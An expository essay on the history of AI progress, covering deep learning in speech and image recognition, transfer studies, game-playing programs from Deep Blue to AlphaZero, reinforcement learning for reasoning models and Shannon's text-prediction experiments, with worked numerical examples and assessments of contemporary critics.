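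But the new systems still relied on the specialists' work. The broadcast-news network took IBM's best hand-engineered features as input. Older recognisers also produced the training labels by matching each frame of a transcribed recording to a state, and Hinton and colleagues reported that a better old recogniser led to a better network. The deep network was a very good replacement for one component of a system that people had designed for speech.

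### How AlexNet labelled a photograph

The best-known image result came from the 2012 round of the yearly ImageNet contest, which used a large collection of photographs labelled by hand. That round had about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them fine distinctions such as breeds of dog. Contestants could give five labels for each test picture, and the top-5 error is the percentage of pictures for which none of the five was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winning entry, now called AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

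AlexNet takes in a picture as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A unit connected to all of them would need 150,528 weights. AlexNet's first layer uses convolution instead. Each filter covers only 11 by 11 pixels at a time and applies the same 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights across the picture.

A simple 3 by 3 filter might have −1s in its left column, 0s in its middle column and 1s in its right column. Over a patch of even brightness, the left and right columns cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with brightness 1 on the left and 9 on the right, the output is 3 × (9 − 1) = 24. The filter therefore detects edges that go from dark to bright, from left to right, anywhere in the picture. Training, rather than a programmer, set the values in AlexNet's filters, and many of them became detectors of edges and patches of colour.

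After some layers, the network keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. This step, called pooling, lets a feature move by a few pixels without changing the result much. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every output of the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. Each convolutional layer holds at most 1% of the network's 60 million weights, but removing any one of these layers made the results worse.

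Training so many layers had long been difficult. Backpropagation carries the error signal back from the last layer to the first, and at each layer multiplies it by the slope of the unit's activation function. Many earlier networks used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Seven such layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4^7 = 16,384, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet's units return zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, so the slope for an active unit is 1 and does not shrink the signal, which makes training much faster.

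The network had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.28 million pictures. That is about 47 weights per picture, enough to memorise a great deal. The main remedy was dropout. For each training picture, the program set the outputs of a randomly chosen half of the units in two of the late layers to zero. A unit therefore couldn't rely on any particular other unit to correct its errors, and had to detect something useful on its own. After training, the program used all the units but halved their outputs, so that the next layer received sums of about the same size as during training.

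Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained the network on two graphics processors with three gigabytes of memory each. They split the network between the processors, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Averaging the predictions of seven networks improved the contest entry's accuracy. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) reported in *DeCAF* that a single network's first choice was wrong for 40.7% of validation pictures, against 36.7% for the seven together. But averaging doesn't account for the lead. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a summary of the AlexNet paper with the same title, reports that one eight-layer network had a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest pictures, against 25.7% for the best earlier method.

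Few of AlexNet's ingredients were new. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained one on graphics chips about 60 times faster than an ordinary processor could, and it beat people in an image-recognition contest. Someone who followed these smaller contests had reason to take the method seriously a year before AlexNet's ImageNet result made it hard for anyone in computer vision to ignore.

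### What the networks made unnecessary

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, vision researchers treated sight as a problem in applied mathematics. Many expected that before a machine could name an object, it would have to solve a series of subtasks, such as tracing outlines, separating the object from its background and recovering its three-dimensional shape. They developed a good deal of geometry and probability theory for these subtasks. By 1995, some in the field were already arguing that object detection didn't need many of them.

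The leading systems of the 2000s used less geometry than earlier ones, but people still designed the formulas that described each region of a picture, for instance by counting how many edges ran in each direction. These systems used learning mostly for the final decision. AlexNet learned every stage from its labelling errors and was not specifically trained to separate an object, such as a dog, from the background.

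The image researchers did build in the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Convolution and pooling both depend on it. The speech researchers couldn't simply copy the idea, since a pattern at a high frequency means something different from the same pattern at a low one. Hinton and colleagues described convolutional networks for speech, and the version that worked for recognition shared weights only between nearby frequencies. The common element in the two fields was a stack of layers with adjustable weights, trained by backpropagation on many labelled examples.

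That overlap is narrower than the phrase "one algorithm" suggests, but earlier successes such as Deep Blue had much less in common with work in other fields. Hinton helped write both the speech paper and the AlexNet paper, so they are not independent discoveries. This hardly matters for the question of generality, because a similar procedure still beat the established methods of two fields.

### Reusing what a network had learned

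The procedure worked on sound and pictures. In 2013 and 2014, three groups tested whether a trained network also contained anything that would help with a task it had not seen.

Donahue and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze its weights, and recorded the outputs of one of its late layers for each new picture. They then trained only a linear classifier, which scores each label using a weighted sum of those outputs. On Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 categories, this method reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training examples per category. The previous best method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, had reached 84.3%. With one example per category, the new method's accuracy was 33.0%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

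Classifying scenes, such as abbeys and diners, was a harder test because the network had been trained to recognise objects. It scored 40.9% across 397 kinds of scene, against 38.0% for the best earlier system. The largest gain came when the training and test pictures were of different types. A classifier trained on Amazon's product photographs recognised 11% of office objects in webcam images when it used standard hand-designed features, and 52% when it used the network's features.

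Some of these comparisons favour the network. Donahue and colleagues pointed out that it had learned from over a million outside photographs, which the older methods on Caltech-101 had not used. They also tested a network of the same design with random weights, and its outputs did about as well as traditional hand-designed features, so part of the performance came from the architecture rather than training.

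Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested a similar network, OverFeat, on a wider series of tasks that gradually moved further from the one it had learned. They reported results with the plain features and with an augmented version, for which they added cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and rescaled the features. All figures are accuracies except those for everyday objects, which are average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones.

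| Task | Best earlier method compared | Plain features | Augmented features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| Bird species | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Flower species | 80.7% | 74.7% | 86.8% |

The plain features outperformed the competing method only on everyday objects, the task closest to ImageNet. On the other three tasks they scored lower until augmentation put them ahead. Augmentation can help other methods too, so the plain results are a better measure of what the network had learned. Those results are still impressive because the competing methods were specialised. The best earlier method for birds used the locations of the beak, wings and other parts, and the best one for flowers first cut the flower out of its background. The competing method for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its detectors.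 The network's features came within about six points of these methods without any of this specialised work.

Specialised knowledge still helped. When Donahue and colleagues combined their features with a hand-built method for locating a bird's parts, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 65.0%. When Razavian and colleagues tested how well the features could find other pictures of the same object, the features did worse than a competing method on sculptures, and the comparison left out systems that checked the three-dimensional geometry of a match.

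In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how general each layer of a network was, which neither earlier study had done. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a network on each. To test the third layer, for example, they copied the first three layers of network A, froze them, put new random layers on top and trained those on B. If the resulting network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were as useful for B as for A.

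Accuracy could also drop because layers that learn together come to depend on each other, and training might not fit new upper layers to frozen lower ones, even for the same task. To measure this effect, the researchers also copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy fell there too when they cut the network in the middle. Subtracting this drop showed how much of the loss came from the features being specific to A.

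The first two layers carried over almost perfectly. Accuracy fell from the third layer on, and in the sixth and seventh layers most of the loss came from features specific to the old categories. The loss was larger when A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones. But when the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, the new network did better than one trained from scratch, by 1.6 percentage points on average. The benefit of having seen other categories first lasted even after training on B's roughly 645,000 pictures.

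All three studies reused features learned from photographs on other photographs, and none used layers trained on images to recognise speech. The same training procedure had worked for both images and speech, but the studies showed learned features transferring only between visual tasks, and less well as those tasks became less similar.

### What contemporaries inferred

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave the best-known sceptical reply in the *New Yorker* in 2012. He compared deep learning to a better ladder, which would not necessarily get anyone to the moon. Looking back in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (*Nautilus*, 2018), he called deep learning a terrific tool for perceptual classification, such as recognising syllables and objects, "but also not a panacea".

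Marcus's ladder analogy is logically sound, since getting better at perception doesn't imply getting closer to everything else, but it is weaker as evidence. We know that ladders can't reach the moon because we know how far away it is and what ladders are made of. Nobody had comparable knowledge about deep learning in 2012, so by comparing it to a ladder, Marcus assumed the limit he needed to demonstrate.

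Five years after AlexNet, Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning in *Deep Learning*, a critical review, and concluded that other techniques would have to supplement it to reach AGI. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) highlighted two of them, the need for very large amounts of data and the failure to generalise. Transfer experiments had already complicated the concern about data by showing that a network could learn a new category from one picture and do far better than chance, but only after it had trained on more than a million other pictures.

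Marcus's conclusion also implicitly concedes that deep learning matters to AGI. If AGI will need to see and hear, and deep learning is the best way to do both, then deep learning is directly relevant even if it supplies only one part. He disagreed with the enthusiasts about whether it would be enough, but on whether it would matter at all, he was closer to them than to someone who thought nobody could name a relevant line of research.

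Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI system called OpenCog, took a similar view in 2014 after Google bought DeepMind and several well-known investors backed Vicarious, a company working on object recognition. He welcomed the money and found the results exciting, but he warned that people had concentrated on problems such as face recognition because statistical learning could handle them with the data and hardware then available. He listed problems it could not handle, including working as a bicycle messenger in New York, writing a newspaper article about a developing story and learning a new language from experience of the world.

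This objection is strong because it identifies a bias in the sample. If researchers choose tasks that suit the method, we should expect a run of successes whether the method is general or has only narrow uses. Goertzel had a rival project to defend, but his list of tasks made the claim testable. If the same line of research succeeded on several of them, that would count heavily against his claim.

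Dileep George, the co-founder of Vicarious, believed that perception was the key to general intelligence. He planned to solve object recognition, then the recognition of events in video, then other aspects of intelligence. The technical papers made narrower predictions. Hinton and colleagues expected deep networks to keep widening their lead over older speech models. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, predicted that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve results. Results did improve. According to the paper's 2016 summary, the winning kind of network had a top-5 error of 7.5% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, though people had also redesigned the networks and made them much deeper. The papers' forecasts were about speech and image recognition, so someone could accept them all and still agree with Marcus.

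### What a careful observer could have concluded in 2013

By the end of 2013, an observer had the speech results, AlexNet and the first of the transfer studies. Three hypotheses about deep learning were worth distinguishing: that it suits only a few tasks, that it works across perception but is of little use elsewhere, and that it works for most of what a person's mind can do. The numbers below are invented, and the third column gives the probability of the 2013 evidence under each hypothesis.

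| Deep learning works for | Probability before | Probability of the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few tasks | 70% | 0.05 | 18.9% |
| Perception, but little else | 25% | 0.5 | 67.6% |
| Most intellectual tasks | 5% | 0.5 | 13.5% |

The evidence counts heavily against the first hypothesis. The Bing recipe also worked on Switchboard, deep learning beat the established methods for both speech and images, and frozen layers gave good results on birds and scenes. All of this would be unlikely if the method had only a few lucky applications. These results also count against Sinick's impression that impressive programs depended on algorithms designed for one task. The speech paper and AlexNet were both public before he wrote.

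The evidence is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so their odds stay at 5 to 1. Further successes in perception would not change those odds, so even if they ruled out the first hypothesis, the probability of the third could not rise above one in six on these starting figures. Marcus's argument is right about this, and the point doesn't depend on knowing where the ladder ends. Only evidence from outside perception could separate the two hypotheses, and in 2013 there was only a little of it, such as networks that learned to play Atari games from the screen and lists of numbers that captured some of the meaning of words.

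The probability that deep learning would produce AGI had almost tripled, to 13.5%. That was still far too low to predict that it would, and people can disagree about whether it was a "reasonable chance". The probability that deep learning would supply at least the perceptual part of AGI, if AGI needs one, had risen from 30% to about 81%. Funders who wanted to back relevant research therefore had good reason to rank deep learning near the top. The claim that nobody could foresee which work would contribute to AGI was already too strong by then.

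Early successes in speech recognition did not reliably show which details of the method mattered. The revival of deep networks in speech began with generative pretraining, in which layers first learn, one at a time, to model the sound without labels. Early successes with it drew other speech researchers back to deep networks. By 2012 Hinton and colleagues had concluded that most of the improvement came from other changes, mainly using neighbouring frames and predicting more finely divided states. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error by less than one percentage point, and choosing the initial random weights carefully gave much of the same reduction in training time. A student who took up deep learning in 2010 because of generative pretraining would have chosen a very good line of research for a reason that its leaders largely gave up within two years.

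## Game-playing programs, from chess to Go

Deep learning's success at recognising speech and pictures left open whether it was useful outside perception. Games were a better test, because a good player has to choose actions whose results may come many moves later. AI research on games also has a much longer history, which began with chess.

### What people expected from chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician and founder of information theory, was one of the first to describe how a computer could play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he conceded that such a program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would act as a "wedge" in attacking more significant problems. He listed machines that might follow, including ones to translate languages, route telephone calls, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions. Chess suited the purpose because its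 rules and goal are exact and the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. People also generally believed that playing chess well required thinking, so if a program played skilfully, they would have to either accept that a machine could think or narrow their definition of thinking.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, suggested in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

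Their hope depended on chess skill being a sign of general ability in machines, as it is in people. Chollet later pointed out that it need not be.

### How Deep Blue worked

A computer can't play perfect chess by examining every possible game. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and then estimating how good each resulting position was with a formula such as:

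score = White's points − Black's points

Shannon valued a queen at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3, a pawn at 1 and the king at 200, so that losing the king outweighs everything else. Each side also loses half a point for each badly placed pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a rook ahead and two pawns behind, and has ten more legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4.

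The program assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and after Black's best reply to each, the scores are +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the first move. A deeper search repeats this procedure, working back from the last positions to the present one.

Programmers later found alpha-beta search, which skips much of the work. Suppose the program has calculated that one possible move secures at least +1. If it then finds a reply to a second possible move that leads to −7, it can reject the second move without considering Black's other replies.

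IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, was a much faster and more refined version of this design. It used 480 chips made only for chess (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Their designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, originally wanted to see what would happen if he made an earlier type of chess machine about a thousand times faster. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on average, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 30 possible moves at each turn, that is enough to search every line about seven turns deep. Alpha-beta search can roughly double that depth if the program considers the best moves first.

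Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of the machine's designers, credited the win to its speed, but also to search extensions that followed some lines further than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The designers tried to put every principle of evaluation from chess books onto the chip. They also added terms to deal with each known weakness of computer players.

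### Why the victory led almost nowhere

Very little of this was useful for anything except chess. The chips generated chess moves, and the evaluation function contained what people knew about pawns and exposed kings. The search method was more general, but it needed exact rules and a fairly small number of options. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", noted that chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the move tree (quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki).

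Go is a board game in which players surround territory with identical stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so searching 36 billion positions, as Deep Blue did in chess, would cover every line of play to a depth of only four turns. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go either, because a stone's value depends almost entirely on the stones around it. In 1997 Go programs still lost to good amateurs.

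HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Deep Blue)* describes Deep Blue's victory as a disappointment to many AI researchers, who had wanted a machine to win by more general methods. People had mostly taken the second of Shannon's two options and decided that good chess did not require thinking. The way Deep Blue worked justified this conclusion, since its designers had done most of the work that would have required general ability.

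Chess also left out abilities that proved much harder to program. Mitchell quotes Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought nearly the opposite, that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of much older and more powerful skills of perception and movement. If Moravec is right, a chess program avoids most of the difficulty, because it receives the exact position of every piece as input.

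### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, used the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" for the mistake of expecting too much from an early success. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thought the phrase described most AI research up to that time. Researchers succeeded at a simple task, expected great things and then failed at more complicated tasks.

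Calling something a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. But early success is weak evidence about obstacles that appear only later. Dreyfus was attacking the idea, as he later put it, that researchers had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Two editors of a well-known AI anthology had argued that programs were at the low end of such a continuum and that nobody had proved it contained an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus answered that different kinds of intelligent behaviour were discontinuous. He was right that the lack of a proven hurdle is not evidence that continued progress of the same kind would lead to AI.

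One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems written in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and tried to turn the pieces into equations, so it treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow called the program a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. But it worked only because its input was always algebra, and there was no obvious way to extend the method to ordinary English.

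*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short post on LessWrong, compares the mistake to treating an ascent of Everest as a good start on a trip to the moon. The climber gets closer by almost 9 of the 384,000 kilometres, but distance is a poor measure of progress when the rest of the journey needs a rocket. The post also warns against the opposite mistake of working ineffectively on the real problem when work on a related one might show what solving the real one requires.

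Pointing out the fallacy refutes the claim that every improvement is progress towards AGI, but it doesn't identify which improvements lead nowhere. Dreyfus described enthusiasm about the perceptron as "a perfect illustration" of the fallacy. The evidence in 1972 supported him, since perhaps a hundred groups had tried such machines and found that they did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse on harder ones. Yet the perceptron was an ancestor of today's deep networks, which recognise complex patterns and use language. Dreyfus thought a machine would need a body to do these things.

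A better test is to ask how a program could be extended to larger domains, a question Dreyfus borrowed from Marvin Minsky's list for judging AI programs. Researchers can answer it by trying to extend the program. Extending Deep Blue would have meant replacing its chips and evaluation function, which were most of the machine.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program received the screen image, the score and a list of possible joystick actions, but no description of game objects such as balls or paddles.

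They used a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Their method, called Q-learning, estimates a number Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. It is the total future reward the player can expect after that action if it plays as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each action, the program corrects its estimate:

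Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over every action a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α is the step size.

Suppose the old estimate of an action's value is 2, the action earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this result implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate is 3.5 below this, so the program raises it by a tenth of the difference, from 2 to 2.35. As the program repeats this, value spreads backwards from rewards to the earlier actions that led to them.

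A program can't keep a table of every possible screen, so Mnih and colleagues trained a convolutional network to take in the last four screens and output a Q value, an estimate of discounted future reward, for each action. They used gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the chosen action's Q value and the reward received plus the discounted Q value of the best next action. Successive screens are nearly identical, which makes training unstable, so the program stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them.

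The 2013 version played seven games. It did better than earlier learning methods on six and beat an expert human player on three. In 2015 the team published results for 49 games. They used the same architecture and learning settings for every game, but trained a separate network from random weights for each, with the equivalent of about 38 days of play. A professional games tester, who had about two hours to practise each game, provided the comparison:

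relative score = (program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Network | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The networks reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, jump a gap and avoid a skull before scoring anything. The program explored mostly by trying random actions. If a game required ten particular actions in a row, with 18 to choose from each time, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until the program succeeds, it receives no reward and has nothing to learn from.

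These results were much better evidence about generality than Deep Blue's victory. The same method worked on dozens of games without adjustment, and the team published its failures as well as its successes. But the games had a lot in common, including a small screen, few possible actions and, usually, frequent rewards.

The trained networks were also extremely narrow. A network that had learned Breakout could not play Pong. In 2017, researchers at Vicarious, the company that had hoped to reach general intelligence through perception, tested a newer reinforcement-learning system on Breakout. When they raised the paddle slightly, a change a person would hardly have noticed, the system's performance collapsed.

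### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Yudkowsky (2017) summarises its design in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. A policy network predicted good moves, a value network evaluated positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. The policy network first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself.

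In 1972, Dreyfus thought chess programs lacked an equivalent of a master's ability to see which parts of the board were promising or threatening. He expected that a player who had this ability and left a machine to count out the possible moves would be formidable. AlphaGo's networks supplied a version of this ability, and its search counted out the moves.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. Its single network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first these outputs are useless. The program then plays itself, searching ahead before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, because it examines the positions that follow. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its estimates of who will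 win better match the outcomes of the games.

For instance, the network might give a move a probability of 10%. If the search then finds that the move leads to good positions, it might devote 60% of its effort to that move. Training raises the network's probability from 10% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better estimate. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

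AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, applied nearly the same procedure to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that, like Deep Blue, relied on fast search and hand-written evaluation. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero made up for this by choosing much more effectively which positions to examine.

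AlphaZero's method extended to other board games far more easily than Deep Blue's did, though DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game. The method also depended on exact rules, which the program used to calculate the position each possible move would produce. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero relaxed this requirement by learning to predict the consequences it needed for planning, and it played Atari games in addition to chess, shogi and Go. But MuZero still had to play an enormous number of games, and few tasks outside games let a program fail millions of times with almost no consequences.

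### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the meaning of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 over whether a single AI project could suddenly become more capable than the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it was likely and that an AI's architecture, its basic design, would matter a great deal. Hanson expected progress to depend on large amounts of specialised knowledge and on components from many firms. In *How Different AGI Software*, a reply to Yudkowsky about earlier Go programs, he argued that innovation usually comes in many small lumps and rarely in big ones.

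Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge that Go players had built up over centuries and got a stronger program. The new design was also simpler than the old one, and one laboratory had built it without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

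He accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He argued that if AGI had to be slow, domain-specific and dependent on a large market, a narrow system should not have looked like AlphaGo. He asked anyone who thought the real world would be different to state that assumption explicitly, so that people could watch for evidence against it.

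Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson thought the best evidence would come from systems with broad abilities, of which the human brain was arguably the only example, and that one capable narrow system relying mainly on one tool provided little evidence.

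Several readers thought this gave AlphaGo Zero too little weight. One pointed out that it had replaced the complicated combination of components that earlier game programs had needed with something simpler. Another counted it as a third or fourth data point, because similar networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said long-run data could change his mind if it showed that AI systems kept gaining ability without becoming more complex.

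AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a simple learning method could replace a large amount of specialised knowledge when the rules are exact and the program can practise without limit. It was weak evidence about tasks without those advantages, which include most of what people do. Mitchell cites Marcus's example of charades, which requires acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking.

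Later systems came closer to passing the commenter's test than one would expect from Hanson's argument. Language models gained a wide range of abilities mainly because developers scaled up a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. The models' progress supports his claim about simplicity more than his claim about foom, since several companies built comparable models.

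### How reinforcement learning came back

In the late 2010s many researchers saw game-playing agents as a main route to AGI. DeepMind moved on to the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI to Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI's program beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play against itself, though it could handle only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and three co-authors argued that maximising reward in a rich environment would be enough to produce general intelligence.

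By then pretraining on text was overtaking this approach. A single language model could translate, summarise and answer questions, while a champion Dota program could only play Dota. Researchers still used reinforcement learning, but in a secondary role, mostly to make language models behave in ways people preferred.

Reinforcement learning became central again in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025.

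DeepSeek's engineers started with a pretrained language model and had it attempt each problem several times. A simple program checked the final answers and gave, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the incorrect attempts less likely. In one experiment that used no human-written examples of reasoning after pretraining, the model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

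This method has the same weakness as the Atari program in Montezuma's Revenge. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A language model with random weights would almost never answer a question correctly, so it would be stuck. Pretraining solves much of this problem because a pretrained model already succeeds some of the time.

Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many. In these cases, training seemed mainly to make the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. This doesn't show that longer training on harder tasks would have the same limit.

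The broad idea of learning from the results of one's own attempts therefore came back, as did spending more computing time on harder decisions, which AlphaGo did when it searched. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari results, did not become the main way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek's method also replaced the value network with the group's average score. Unlike the Atari and board-game programs, these models did not need a separate network for each task.

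Tree search had a more mixed record. DeepSeek's engineers tried a version inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero but could not make it work well at scale. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and they found it hard to train a model to judge unfinished reasoning. Search did better in formal mathematics, where software can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method. In 2024, it and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model writing proofs in ordinary language had solved five of the six problems.

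By 2026 companies were also using reinforcement learning to train models for programming and long computer tasks, where passing a test or finishing a job can provide the reward. But they still began with models pretrained on human writing, which gave the models enough early successes for reinforcement learning to work. Yudkowsky had emphasised that AlphaGo Zero became stronger after its makers discarded everything people knew about Go, whereas the reasoning models that followed depended on a much larger body of human knowledge.

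## Predicting text, from Shannon to today's language models

Pretraining gives a model one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. Claude Shannon studied a version of this task a year after his chess paper. He wanted to know how much information English carries per letter, and wasn't trying to build an intelligent machine.

### Guessing the next letter

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right letter after each mistake. One guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. In the phrase "reading lamp on the desk", this person missed the D of "desk" but got the other three letters right. In a second version, the guesser kept trying until each letter was right, and got 79 of 102 characters on the first guess.

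Context made the guesses much more accurate. Someone who knows none of the earlier letters does best by guessing a space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100 earlier letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A choice among 27 equally likely characters (26 letters and a space) carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. He calculated from the guesses that English carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. The difference reflects what an English speaker knows about spelling, grammar and, to some extent, everyday life, such as where people put reading lamps.

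### The claim that prediction needs general knowledge

Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), turned this into a claim about AI. Answering "What are roses?", he argued, seems to require the same knowledge of the world as completing "Roses are". He later gave a fuller argument in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009). Suppose a machine knows how probable every possible string of text is in human conversation. Then it can work out how people would answer any question:

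P(answer given question) = P(question followed by answer) ÷ P(question)

If a question has a probability of 10 in a trillion, and the question followed by "yes" has a probability of 6 in a trillion, people answer "yes" 60% of the time. A machine that answered every question with the same frequencies as people would be indistinguishable from a person, and so would pass the Turing test.

Marcus Hutter, the AI researcher who devised AIXI, started a prize in 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. Compression and prediction are nearly the same problem, because a good code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a character predicted with probability p. A character with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* uses a passage with missing words to illustrate why good prediction needs understanding. One gap, marked [7],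 is in "there are [7] types", just before a list of two, so filling it takes some grasp of counting.

The argument is sound for a perfect predictor. It is much weaker for an imperfect one, because most of the score comes from easy things such as spelling and common phrases. Suppose one word in a hundred depends on reasoning, and a predictor that can reason gives that word a probability of 1, while one that can't gives it 1/2. Reasoning then saves one bit per hundred words, or about 0.002 bits per character, so two programs could have almost identical scores and very different abilities.

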